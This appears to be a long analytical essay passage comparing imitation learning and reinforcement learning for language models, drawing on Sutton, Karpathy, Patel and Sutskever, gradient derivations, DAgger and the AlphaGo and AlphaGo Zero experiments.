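Karpathy (2025) responded to the Sutton interview in *Animals vs Ghosts*, published on 1 October 2025, three days before Patel's response. He accepts much of Sutton's criticism. People write the text for pretraining, select the examples for fine-tuning and adjust the mix of RL environments, so nobody yet has a single algorithm that could learn from experience in the world alone. He also agrees that animals do no supervised learning, because although they may watch one another, no animal takes control of another's limbs to train it. For Karpathy, the closest equivalent of a person learning from an example would be RL rather than SFT, with a model that reads a worked solution, attempts the problem itself and receives a reward for a correct answer.

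Karpathy is much less sure that the algorithm Sutton wants exists, and he is not persuaded by the two examples people usually offer as proof, AlphaZero and animals. AlphaZero learned Go without human games, but Karpathy considers Go so simple and closed that he calls it "a harder version of tic tac toe". Animals, he argues, do not start from nothing. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes, which it could not do if it had to begin with random muscle twitches, as an RL agent does. Evolution has already given its brain a powerful starting state. Developers cannot rerun evolution, but they can pretrain a model on the internet, which Karpathy calls "our crappy evolution", a practical way to avoid a cold start.

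The zebra is a good answer to Sutton's favourite example, the squirrel, because the squirrel also inherits a great deal. But evolution got its results by selection, not imitation. Animals that behaved badly left fewer offspring, which is much closer to reward than to next-token prediction. So the zebra shows that a good prior is valuable, but not that copying is a good way to get one. Patel noticed that the order differs too. Evolution produced agents with goals, some of which later became able to imitate, while developers start with a pure imitator and try to turn it into an agent. He wrote of the developers' approach, "Maybe this won't work!"

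It is also unclear how much evolution can pass on. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), Patel writes that the human genome is about 3 gigabytes, of which only 1–2% codes for proteins, while a leading model's weights take up terabytes. (At two bits per letter, the genome is under one gigabyte, which helps his argument.) The genome is too small to hold a finished set of connections, so Patel thinks evolution is more likely to have found good settings for learning and good things to learn from. A short set of instructions can still produce a lot of useful wiring, as the zebra shows, but probably not the knowledge in an encyclopedia, which pretraining supplies.

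In Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, Sutskever says evolution may well have given people a strong prior for seeing, hearing and moving, which mattered to their ancestors for many millions of years. That prior can't explain why people also learn mathematics and programming so reliably, since neither existed until recently. He takes this as a sign that people have a better way of learning. ishankhire also thinks animals are much better than language models at learning from little data. If Sutskever is right, a better prior will not by itself close the gap between language models and people.

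Sutskever sees two advantages in pretraining: there is an enormous amount of text, and nobody has to think hard about which parts to use, because it already covers much of what people do and think. He complains that the resulting models generalise "dramatically worse than people", but he does not conclude that pretraining was a mistake. He later clarified that scaling up current methods will keep bringing improvements but that "something important" will still be missing, according to The Decoder (2025). Jerry Tworek, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks continuous learning is one missing piece, The Decoder reported in January 2026. Sutskever says he has ideas about how to fix the problem but cannot discuss them, so outsiders can assess only his account of the problem.

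Karpathy also leaves the outcome open. He calls today's models "ghosts", imperfect replicas of what people have written. Further training might make them more like animals, or they might stay different from animals, as planes are from birds, and still be extremely useful.

### Experience that experts have to prepare

Once a model moves from pretraining to RL, people have to decide what it should practise. Sutskever told Patel that, from what he hears, every company has teams that keep producing new RL environments, and he suspects they base these on the public tests they want to score well on. He compares the resulting model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well, and will probably have the better career. Too much training like the first student's could explain why models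 do so well on tests but make strange mistakes in ordinary work.

By June 2026, Patel had come to see human data as essential to RL as well. He described RL as a way to make synthetic data, in which a checker picks the attempts worth learning from. Since the model must first produce some good attempts, he concluded that developers need vast numbers of expert demonstrations of every skill they want the model to have.

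Patel found examples in the job listings of Mercor and Surge, which recruit experts to produce training data. The companies sought specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to write realistic securities filings, and consultants to prepare market research. He estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write sample answers, explain their reasoning, and write grading criteria. The industry earns billions of dollars a year.

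If this is right, Patel's October argument holds up, because RL needs a prior, but the human contribution looks much larger. In October, one broad stock of text seemed enough to start a process that could then continue by learning from results. In June, each new skill needed its own supply of human work, which is the dependence Sutton objects to. That also weakens the comparison to fossil fuels as a bridge to something else, because training would still need new human work for each skill.

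However, the evidence for such a strong dependence is indirect. Job listings and revenue show that laboratories find expert data worth buying, but not that their models couldn't learn without it. Patel also cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that models with downloadable weights lag the best closed ones by only four months. Rivals can collect data by questioning a public model but can't copy its training techniques that way, so he infers that data accounts for most of the progress. But published research and staff who change employers could also help rivals catch up. Developers such as DeepSeek-AI also already use models to build many of their training tasks, so a growing share of this work may not need experts.

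### Why Patel came to expect superintelligence by 2030

In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) asked three researchers what technical obstacle might keep superintelligence from arriving by 2036. Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra suggested that models could master everything people put into a training environment and still fail outside it. He thought this unlikely, because RL already generalises to some extent in practice. John Schulman, who led the RLHF work behind ChatGPT, expected that poor judgement and an inability to check their own work would keep holding models back. Charlie O'Neill of the AI company Baseten said the answer depends on how far the current recipe is from the best learner that could run on a chip.

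By November, Patel no longer thought such weaknesses would delay superintelligence for long. On the 13th, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Progress in mathematics did the most to change his mind. In 2024, models could barely solve any problems from a high-school competition. In 2025, they won olympiad gold, and in autumn 2026 an OpenAI model took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions with a million-dollar reward.

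Patel still doubted that language models learn well. He told Max Farrens, his general manager, that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. He now argued that a system with such narrow strengths could still improve AI in general and help find a better way of learning, because a program can check many results in AI research, as in mathematics. This resembles his October prediction that language models would build successors along Sutton's lines, but with a much earlier date.

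Patel's account of data had also changed. He and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. The data had improved mainly because researchers got better at filtering it and at generating synthetic text. Patel thinks machine-learning researchers can do this work without expertise in any other field, so AI that is good at machine learning could do it too. That inference is reasonable for pretraining, but the comparison doesn't cover the expert demonstrations that worried him in June. Replacing a lawyer's knowledge of securities filings may be harder than building a better filter for web pages.

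Cindy Wu, a critic on X, objected that somebody has to define a measure of improvement that an AI cannot game, and that this is most of the work. Patel answered that good measures already exist, such as a model's loss on text it has not seen. This loss is easy to check, but it measures how well the model predicts what people wrote, so a lower loss means a better imitator and not necessarily a better learner. Patel also suggested measuring how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen. This fits his prediction better, because the AI has to learn from its own play.

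## Whether imitation is itself a kind of reinforcement learning

Another reason Patel gives for combining the two kinds of learning is that he doesn't think they are very different. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he called imitation learning "just short horizon RL" with episodes one token long. The model guesses the next token and gets a reward based on how well it predicted the real one. Patel had made a similar argument to Sutton in their interview, comparing the model to a child who tries to say a word and gets it wrong. Sutton answered that the model was still learning from training data, not from experience.

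### The two gradients for one token

Patel's claim is precise enough to check with a little calculus. Let π(a) be the probability that the model gives to token a after some stretch of text, and let a* be the token that really comes next. The gradient of a quantity, written ∇, is the direction in which to change the weights to raise that quantity fastest. Imitation raises log π(a*), so it follows

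∇ log π(a*) = ∇π(a*) / π(a*)

For RL, let the model draw a token according to its own probabilities, and give it a reward of 1 if it draws a* and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is simply π(a*), and its gradient is

∇π(a*) = π(a*) · ∇ log π(a*)

Both updates push the weights in the same direction on average, but the average RL update is smaller by a factor of π(a*), the probability the model gives the right token. If that probability is 0.001, the RL update is on average 1,000 times smaller, because the model samples the right token about once in 1,000 tries and, in this simple form of RL, learns nothing from the other 999. In imitation, the text supplies the right token every time. At a probability of 0.9, the RL update is 90% as large, so the difference matters mostly early in training.

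A simplified calculation shows roughly how much time imitation can save. If training adjusts a single number, the log-odds of the right token, at a rate equal to the gradient, raising the probability from 0.001 to 0.5 takes about 8 units of training time with imitation and about 1,013 with RL. Starting from 1 in 250,624, the probability of a random guess from the K2 Team's vocabulary, it takes about 13 units with imitation and about 250,000 with RL. GRPO partly offsets this difference by giving rare successes a larger advantage, but at a probability of 0.001, only about 6% of groups of 64 attempts would contain a success.

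The two methods can also produce different models. Suppose that 60% of the texts that begin "The meeting starts at" continue with "nine" and 40% with "ten". Imitation trains a model to give "nine" a probability of 0.6 and "ten" 0.4. RL with a reward for matching the text trains it to always choose "nine", which earns the reward 60% of the time, while the imitator would earn it only 52% of the time. Imitation therefore preserves the variety in human writing, which RL reduces by dropping continuations that are less likely to be rewarded.

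### Taking the claim literally

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) rewrote the imitation gradient as an RL gradient in *On the Generalization of SFT*. The reward is 1 when the model's output exactly matches the demonstration, but it carries an extra weight of 1/π, where π is the probability the model assigned to that output. A match with a probability of one in a thousand therefore counts 1,000 times as much as it would in RL. Wu and colleagues regard this weight as a defect because a few improbable tokens can dominate the updates, and the model then memorises them.

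The proposed remedy, dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), multiplies each token's loss by the probability the model currently gives that token, and treats this multiplier as a constant when computing the gradient. This cancels the extra weight and leaves exactly the RL gradient for one token. Patel's description is therefore literally true of DFT but only roughly true of ordinary next-token training.

Wu and colleagues trained several models on 100,000 worked mathematics problems and measured their average accuracy on five test sets. The small model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B started at 15.9%. Ordinary SFT raised it to 18.0%, and DFT raised it to 31.6%. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, SFT lowered the model's accuracy from 15.9% to 12.6%, while DFT raised it to 27.1%.

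On factual questions, the order was reversed. SFT raised accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real users' questions with answers from Wikipedia, from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%. Wu and colleagues explain that DFT reinforces what the model already believes, which helps with reasoning it has partly learned but not with facts it doesn't know. The weight that makes imitation fast at first therefore helps with new material but can hurt afterwards. Pretraining a randomly initialized network with DFT would probably be very slow.

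### Where the likeness ends

In next-token training, the author of the text has already chosen the action. Patel's one-token episode rewards the model for matching that choice, so the reward requires having the answer in advance. Software tests need no stored answer and pass any program that works, including one nobody has written before, whereas the next-token loss doesn't reward a correct program that differs from the one in the training data.

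Because of teacher forcing, a guess in next-token training also has no effect on what follows. RL researchers call this kind of problem a contextual bandit, a series of separate choices in situations that the learner doesn't influence. In a full RL problem, each action helps determine the situation in which the model chooses the next one. For example, if a model deletes the wrong file, it has to do the rest of the task without that file.

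Long episodes raise the problem of credit. If a model writes T tokens and then receives a single reward R, the basic RL update follows

R · [∇ log π(a₁) + ∇ log π(a₂) + … + ∇ log π(a_T)]

The same R multiplies every term, as the advantage does in basic GRPO, so when a 10,000-token solution fails, nothing in the training signal shows that the mistake was at token 300. Imitation avoids this problem by scoring each token separately, but a model trained that way can't discover that an action helps later. Stopping to check a sum, for example, uses tokens and is only worthwhile because it makes the final answer more likely to be right. An imitator will check about as often as checks appear in its training examples, while RL can make checking more common if it leads to more correct answers.

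Imitation and RL still differ when a whole answer is treated as one long action. The RL signal for reproducing a demonstration is then the imitation signal multiplied by the probability of the entire answer, which is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ for 100 tokens with a probability of 0.8 each. Wu and colleagues tried a version of DFT that weighted whole answers in this way, and the model's accuracy was 15.8%, about the same as before training.

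### Errors that build on each other

Once teacher forcing ends, a language model has to continue from its own output, including its mistakes. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) use an earlier bound by Ross and Bagnell to explain how these mistakes can compound. If a learner copies an expert and makes a mistake with probability ε per step in the situations the expert gets into, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes over a task of T steps, compared with only Tε if mistakes did not lead to further mistakes. The first mistake can happen at any step, and it may take the learner into a situation no demonstration covered, where it keeps making mistakes until the end.

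The bound is tight, meaning that some tasks are this bad. In an example by Kääriäinen that is close to next-token training, the learner predicts each item in a sequence from the one before, and during training it always sees the correct previous item. With an error rate of 0.0001 and a sequence of 1,000 items, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 47 expected mistakes, compared with 0.1 if mistakes didn't spread.

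Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which collects data from the situations the learner itself gets into:

1. Record an expert doing the task, and train a policy to copy the expert.
2. Let this policy do the task, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the expert's answers to the data, train a new policy on all of it, and go back to step 2.

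With DAgger, the number of mistakes can grow with T instead of T² if the expert could recover from the learner's mistakes within a few steps and if some available policy can copy the expert well in the situations the learner reaches.

One test of DAgger used the racing game Super Tux Kart, with a track that floats in space. Plain imitation did not improve with more laps of human driving, because the laps were very similar and did not show how to recover from a bad position. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart never fell off the track. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle, so the plain imitator often got stuck against one. DAgger's policies also got stuck in the early rounds, but they learned how to get out.

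The improvement was much smaller in a third test, the one most like generating text. A program read handwritten words letter by letter, using its previous guess to help with the next. Plain imitation got 83.6% of letters right and DAgger got 85.5%. The previous guess was only a small part of the input, so mistakes had little chance to build up. A language model depends far more on its earlier output, but a wrong word is also easier to correct than a fall from a racetrack.

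DAgger uses no reward. An expert supplies the right action, as in any imitation learning, but the situations come from the learner's own attempts. Compounding error therefore comes from training on situations someone else encountered, and a learner can avoid it without RL. On-policy distillation applies the same idea to language models, with a teacher model as the expert, and Gwern's *‘imitation learning’ directory* labels it "DAgger for LLMs". Pretraining can't work this way, because the people who wrote the web aren't available to show how they would recover from a model's mistakes.

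Even without an expert to consult during training, imitation can do better than the T² bound suggests. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed plain imitation from a fixed set of demonstrations, using the same logarithmic loss as language models. The loss for a demonstration is a sum over all its steps, so making it small limits the chance, δ, that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in the episode. More demonstrations make δ smaller. If the total reward for an episode can't exceed R, such departures lower the expected reward by at most about δR, however long the episode is.

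This result requires that the total reward have a fixed limit, that the learner use the same parameters at every step, and that the range of policies it can represent include the expert's. If the learner can earn reward at every step, R grows with T. The number of demonstrations required then grows in proportion to T if the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and in the worst case with T² if the expert's choices vary.

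Language models meet some of these conditions. They use the same weights for every token, and a right-or-wrong reward has a fixed limit. But people continue the same sentence in different ways, and no network is likely to contain an exact copy of everyone who wrote its training data, or ever will if Sutton's big world hypothesis is right. Foster and colleagues describe their results for language generation as "more nuanced". Compounding error is therefore a good reason to let a model practise on its own output at some stage, but not to avoid starting with imitation.

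### How much information each signal carries

Text also gives a model far more information than a right-or-wrong reward. A token that the model gave probability p provides −log₂ p bits, so less likely tokens provide more. A right-or-wrong reward provides at most one bit on average, and only provides a full bit when success and failure are equally likely.

| Probability of the right token or answer | Bits from seeing it in the text | Average bits from a right-or-wrong reward |
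|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.81 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.01 |

As a model knows less, it can learn more from being shown the answer and less from being told that it failed. The gap widens as the text gets longer. If a model's average loss is one bit per token, a text of 10,000 tokens provides 10,000 bits. An attempt of the same length provides at most one bit if only the final answer is checked. Patel made the same point on the Dwarkesh Podcast, noting that a single attempt may run to tens of thousands of tokens.

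These figures are upper limits. Some of the surprise in a text is noise, such as a stranger's phone number, and a model gains nothing general by learning it. RL can collect more bits by sampling many attempts at each problem or by using a reward with more than two values.

A more serious objection is that some bits are more useful than others. Bits from text help to predict what a person wrote, while bits from a reward indicate whether something the model did worked. Wu and colleagues found that the training tokens with the lowest probabilities after DFT were mostly connecting words and punctuation, such as "the", "let" and commas. Predicting these takes many bits but has little to do with whether a solution is right. If a model can already write two plausible proofs, and one contains an error, a single bit that identifies the correct one is more useful than thousands of bits about mathematicians'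 phrasing.

A single bit of reward for whether a proof is correct is useless to a model that can't yet write one. Such feedback is also a slow way to learn facts. A model that guesses the year a bridge opened and is told it is wrong has ruled out one year, while a sentence in a guidebook would have given it the answer. How useful a bit is depends on what the model lacks, which is a reason to train on text first and use reward later.

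Patel used the count to criticise RLVR. That criticism does not apply to Sutton's proposed agent, which would get most of its information through its transition model rather than from reward.

### Supervised learning on successes

Developers often remove bad answers from the data before fine-tuning, and this brings SFT closer to RL. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, start with attempts produced by some reference policy, which may be a person or another model. Each attempt has a reward R of 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed. If the reference policy gives an attempt probability π_ref and the model gives it probability p, the model's expected reward is

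J = average over the reference attempts of (p / π_ref) · R

Since x is never smaller than 1 + log x, it follows that

J ≥ average over the reference attempts of R · log p, plus a constant

The right-hand side is the sum of the log-probabilities of the successes alone, which is the SFT objective. Fine-tuning on successes therefore raises a lower bound on the expected reward. The bound is close to the true value while the model resembles the source of its data, and it loosens as the model becomes less like that source.

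A machine with two levers illustrates the drawback of training only on successes. The left lever wins half the time, and the right lever always wins. A reference policy that picks at random produces twice as many successes with the right lever as with the left. A model fine-tuned on those successes pulls the right lever two-thirds of the time and wins 5/6 of its games, though it could win them all by always pulling the right lever. Filtering out the failures removed the evidence that the left lever is worse.

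Qin and Springenberg's version of SFT weights each success by how likely a recent copy of the model is to produce it, relative to the reference policy. In the lever example, the first round of training gives odds of 2 to 1 in favour of the right lever. If each round runs to completion before the weights change, the odds become 4 to 1, then 8 to 1, and eventually the model pulls only the right lever. The same feedback could make a model settle on one poor kind of answer, so Qin and Springenberg limit the size of the weights.

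They fine-tuned a model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 carefully chosen reasoning examples. It solved 66.7% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, compared with 56.7% for ordinary SFT on the same data, a difference of only three problems out of 30. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the scores were 64.1% and 60.6%.

*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes ordinary SFT as the special case of RL in which every reward is +1 and the data come from a fixed source that doesn't depend on the model. Without negative examples, training tends to keep the model close to that source, which limits how far it can improve before it needs new samples. *NFT* introduces a supervised method that learns from the model's own wrong answers instead of discarding them, without an outside teacher. A model can therefore learn from failure without a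 conventional RL algorithm, as long as something identifies the failures.

Qin and Springenberg's result requires data filtered to keep successes, so it doesn't make pretraining RL for useful goals. Developers filter web text for quality, but nobody has checked whether each writer achieved what they were trying to do.

### Adding the two objectives

Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, combine both kinds of learning in one objective: earn as much reward as possible while staying close to a set of demonstrations. Its gradient is a sum of two parts:

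average over the model's own attempts of R · ∇ log π(attempt) + μ · average over the demonstrations of ∇ log π(demonstration)

The first part is RL and the second is imitation, and the number μ sets their relative importance. Lv and colleagues conclude that the two can train a model together "without intrinsic conflict". This is too strong, because two objectives can be added together even when their gradients point in opposite directions. For example, if the demonstrators never check their work but checking leads to more correct answers, imitation makes checks rarer while RL makes them more common, and μ determines which effect is stronger.

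Their practical method, Hybrid Post-Training, mostly avoids this conflict by using one signal at a time, with demonstrations for problems where the model can learn little or nothing from reward. The model attempts each problem eight times. Qwen models imitate a worked solution if all eight attempts fail, and learn from their own attempts by RL if at least one succeeds. A weaker Llama model uses imitation when two or fewer attempts succeed.

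With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the hybrid averaged 52.7% on six mathematics test sets. SFT alone reached 44.5%, GRPO alone 43.1%, and SFT followed by GRPO 46.5%. On a set of 500 problems, the hybrid model solved 58 that the GRPO model missed but failed on 15 that the GRPO model solved. With Llama-3.1-8B, which started at 4.6%, the hybrid reached 18.2%, compared with 9.6% for GRPO and 5.9% for SFT. SFT alone did slightly better than the hybrid with the Qwen model on AIME 2025. Still, the results support Patel's practical point that the two signals can complement each other, at least in mathematics and for fairly small models.

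### Where the data come from

The two parts of Lv and colleagues' gradient contain the same expression, ∇ log π, but they average it over different data. Several of the methods above differ mainly in this respect:

| Method | Who produces the situations | What the learner receives |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and ordinary SFT | Other people or models | The demonstrator's next token |
| DAgger and on-policy distillation | The learner | An expert's or teacher's choice in each situation |
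| SFT on the model's own correct answers | The learner | A check that selects which answers to copy |
| RL | The learner | A reward |

*Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, 2026) also treats post-training as a mixture of off-policy learning, from data produced by people or other models, and on-policy learning, from data the model produces itself.

Wu and colleagues' experiments suggest that the source of the data matters as well as the loss formula. They had Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B answer 100,000 questions four times each and kept about 140,000 correct answers. Training on these answers instead of the dataset's solutions raised the score of plain fine-tuning from 18.0% to 24.0%, and that of DFT from 31.6% to 35.4%. GRPO, a standard RL algorithm, reached 32.0%. The number of examples changed too, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the data's source, but DFT's supervised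 loss on the model's own correct answers did at least as well here as GRPO.

The formal link therefore shows that Patel is right on one point, that imitation and RL are not rival methods. Their objectives are close enough for developers to add them, alternate between them or move gradually from one to the other. Sutton's objection, however, concerns the source of the data. He wants an agent to learn from what happens when it acts, and someone else's text doesn't record the model's own actions, even if each token is called an episode.

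The next-token loss itself could address much of this objection. If a model chooses and runs a command, then trains on the resulting error message, it is learning to predict the consequences of its own action. Patel suggests that fine-tuning a model on everything it observes would be the closest equivalent to Sutton's transition model, though researchers have told him that the simplest way to do this doesn't work well.

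## What AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero show about human data

Go is a good test of whether the source of the data matters, because DeepMind built superhuman programs for it both with and without human games. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 board, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A player typically has about 250 legal moves, and a game lasts about 150 moves, which makes roughly 10³⁶⁰ possible games. No computer can search them all, so a program has to judge which moves are worth considering and which positions are good. AlphaGo learned to do this partly from human games, while AlphaGo Zero learned only from games it played against itself.

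### How AlphaGo used human games

Silver, Huang and colleagues built AlphaGo much as developers now build language models, with imitation first and RL afterwards (*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, 2016). They collected 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games by strong players on KGS, an online Go server. They then trained a policy network to give a high probability to the move the human player had chosen, using the same loss as next-token training, with moves in place of tokens. On positions it had not seen, the network predicted the player's move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best network from any other group.

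The researchers then copied the weights into a second network and improved it by self-play. It played about 1.28 million games against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, so that it would not learn to beat only its latest opponent. After each game, training followed

z · ∇ log p(move)

for every move, where z is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. This is the same update that a language model gets from a single reward for a whole answer. Imitation had taken about three weeks on 50 graphics processors, and self-play took one day on the same number. Afterwards the self-play network won more than 80% of its games against the imitator. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, a strong amateur-level program that ran 100,000 simulations per move, although the network itself did not look ahead at all. An earlier network that had learned only by imitation won 11% against Pachi.

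A third network, the value network, learned to predict who would win from a given position. When it was trained on human games, it memorised them, because successive positions in a game differ by only one stone but share the same result. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. The researchers therefore had the self-play network play over 30 million games and took one position from each, which changed the error to 0.226 on training positions and 0.234 on new ones. There were too few recorded human games to supply that many independent results, so human data was already running short for one part of AlphaGo in 2015.

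The last component was Monte Carlo tree search, which looks ahead from the current position by running many simulations. At each position in a simulation, it follows the move with the highest value of

Q + u, where u is proportional to P / (1 + N)

Q is the average result of the simulations that have tried the move, N is their number, and P is the probability the policy network gives the move. The search therefore starts with moves to which the policy network gives a high probability and shifts towards moves that have led to good results. When a simulation reaches a new position, AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate with the result of a rollout, which in Go means a very fast simulated game to the end. After the search, AlphaGo plays the move it tried most often.

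AlphaGo's search worked better when P came from the network that imitated people than when it came from the stronger self-play network. Silver and colleagues presumed, but did not test, that this was because people choose a diverse range of promising moves, while RL optimises for the single best one. This difference would affect how soon the search tries alternatives. Suppose two moves have had equally good results so far, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.4 and 0.05. The first move's bonus falls to the level of the second's after seven visits, so the search soon tries both. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.001, this takes about 900 visits, and the search may miss the second move even if it is better.

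The value network, by contrast, worked better when it learned from the self-play network's games than from the imitation network's. So the best version of AlphaGo used imitation to suggest moves and experience to judge positions. It beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. A later version, AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned without them

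Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, presented AlphaGo Zero in 2017. It began with random weights and used one network with two outputs, a probability p for each move and an estimate v of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Training repeated four steps:

1. The program plays games against itself and runs 1,600 search simulations before each move.
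2. For each position, it records the search's preferences among the moves, π, and the eventual result of the game, z.
3. The network trains to predict both.
4. If the new network wins more than 55% of 400 games against the best one so far, it takes over the job of generating games.

The loss for one position is

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The sum runs over all moves a. The term (z − v)² makes the network better at predicting the winner, and the sum makes its move probabilities more like the search's. The term c‖θ‖² keeps the weights θ small, which helps prevent memorising. If the search visits three moves 800, 600 and 200 times early in a game, their target probabilities are 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125. If the player to move goes on to win and the network had estimated v = 0.2, the squared error is 0.64.

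The network can learn from the search because the search usually plays much better than the network does alone. The search uses the network's estimates to look ahead, and corrects some of them based on where the moves lead. Training the network on these corrections makes the next search better. Nautilus' *Artificial Intelligence Learns to Learn Entirely on Its Own* reports that earlier versions of AlphaGo also searched, but only AlphaGo Zero trained on the results of its searches. At first the network's estimates are worthless, but the rules still determine who won each finished game. The network can first learn to recognise won positions near the end of the game, and the search can then use that knowledge to evaluate earlier moves.

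AlphaGo Zero therefore still learned by a kind of imitation. Its loss for moves has the same form as the loss for copying human moves, but the targets come from its own search. The method resembles DAgger and on-policy distillation, except that the teacher, which here is the search, improves as the network does.

This method also seems to have fixed the weakness that made human moves more useful to the 2016 search. The network learned from how the search divided its visits among moves, not only from which moves won. During training, random noise supplied a quarter of the move probabilities at the start of each search, so the search could still try moves that the network rated very unlikely. The human-trained network's advantage in 2016 therefore probably came from the particular form of RL used, not from an inherent limit of self-play.

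AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. After three hours it played like a human beginner, greedily capturing stones. By 19 hours its games showed the basics of territory and influence. It overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours and beat it 100 games to 0 after 72 hours. During training it found many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, then came to prefer variations nobody had known. However, it learned unusually late to read ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early. Training on human games would presumably have taught it to read ladders sooner, but it reached superhuman strength without those games.

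### The test with the same network

AlphaGo Lee had a different design from AlphaGo Zero, so the 100–0 result does not isolate the effect of human data. For a more direct comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a second network with AlphaGo Zero's architecture on human games from KGS. They used almost the same loss, but trained the network to predict the move a person had played and the outcome of the game. They gave the outcome much less weight than in AlphaGo Zero's training, because the network would otherwise have memorised it.

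| | Imitation of human games | Self-play, 3 days | Larger self-play network, 40 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional moves predicted | 54.3% | 49.0% | 51.3% |
| Squared error in predicting who won professional games | 0.207 | 0.177 | 0.180 |

The imitator played better at first, but the self-play program overtook it within 24 hours and became much stronger. Silver and colleagues write that the imitator was also better at predicting the results of professional games, but the errors they list show that the self-play network predicted results better. The same figures show that the self-play network was worse at predicting the professionals' moves.

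We would expect this result from the two objectives. A perfect imitator of the players on KGS would make their mistakes as often as they do. Search can correct some of these mistakes, but the imitation network never learns from the corrections. Nothing in self-play training favored a common human move over a better one. Silver and colleagues suggest that the self-play network may have learned a strategy qualitatively different from human play. The figures support only a moderate difference. The larger network matched slightly more than half of professionals' moves without having seen a human game, and it matched more of them than the smaller network did.

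The test also compares pure imitation with pure self-play, and almost nobody in the debate about language models defends pure imitation. Patel's proposal corresponds to a third program, which would first copy people and then learn from self-play as AlphaGo Zero did. The experiment shows that such a program should not stop after copying people, but it doesn't show whether starting that way would make the program stronger or weaker in the end.

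Silver and colleagues conclude that pure RL needs only a few more hours of training than imitation. This comparison counts elapsed time, which understates the computing required. Each self-play move took about 0.4 seconds. If a game lasted 200 moves, the 4.9 million games would have taken about 12 years to play one after another. DeepMind finished them in three days by running many at once. The human games required almost no computing from DeepMind to generate, because people had already played them.

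### AlphaGo Master against AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Master comes closest to the missing third program. It started by imitating human games, then learned with the same algorithm as AlphaGo Zero. In January 2017 it beat leading professionals 60–0 in online games. To compare AlphaGo Zero with Master, DeepMind trained a larger version of Zero for longer, again from random weights.

| | AlphaGo Master | AlphaGo Zero |
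|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Imitation of human games | Random weights |
| Learning algorithm and type of network | Same as AlphaGo Zero | Same as Master |
| Input | Includes features designed by people | Current and recent positions of the stones, and whose turn it is |
| Fast simulated games during search | Yes | No |
| Network size | Not reported | 40 blocks of layers, twice the earlier number |
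| Self-play training | Not reported | About 40 days, 29 million games |
| Elo rating | 4,858 | 5,185 |
| Games won in their match | 11 | 89 |

Elo ratings measure playing strength. A player with a 200-point lead is expected to win about 75% of games. The 327-point gap between these two programs corresponds to about 87%, close to the 89% that AlphaGo Zero actually won. AlphaGo Zero was clearly stronger, but whether training started from human data was only one of several differences between the programs that could explain this.

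Master's hand-designed features gave the network facts such as how many empty points surrounded a group of stones and whether a ladder would work. In the first AlphaGo, such features had raised move-prediction accuracy only slightly, from 55.7% to 57.0%. Fast simulated games had helped far more. Adding them to the 2016 program, which already had a value network, raised its Elo rating from 2,177 to 2,890. By 2017 the value estimates were much better, so the crude simulations may have been adding more error than information. Removing them could have made AlphaGo Zero stronger even if it had begun with human games.

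Differences in training time or network size could matter just as much. According to *Creator David Silver On AlphaZero's (Infinite?) Strength*, Silver has said that if someone ran the AlphaZero algorithm with more computing power in the future, the new system would beat the old one 100–0. By his estimate, then, more computing power could produce a more lopsided result than 89–11 with no change in the use of human data. Nobody can work out how much of the gap came from these differences without knowing how long Master trained or how large its network was.

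Master also helps explain the 100–0 result. AlphaGo Lee was rated 3,739, and the final AlphaGo Zero was 1,446 points ahead of it. Master, which started from human games, was already 1,119 points ahead, so about three-quarters of the improvement came while still starting from human games. Silver and colleagues trained different networks on the same self-play games and identified two large causes of the improvement. Using a residual network, a more modern type, added over 600 points, and combining the policy and value networks added about 600 more.

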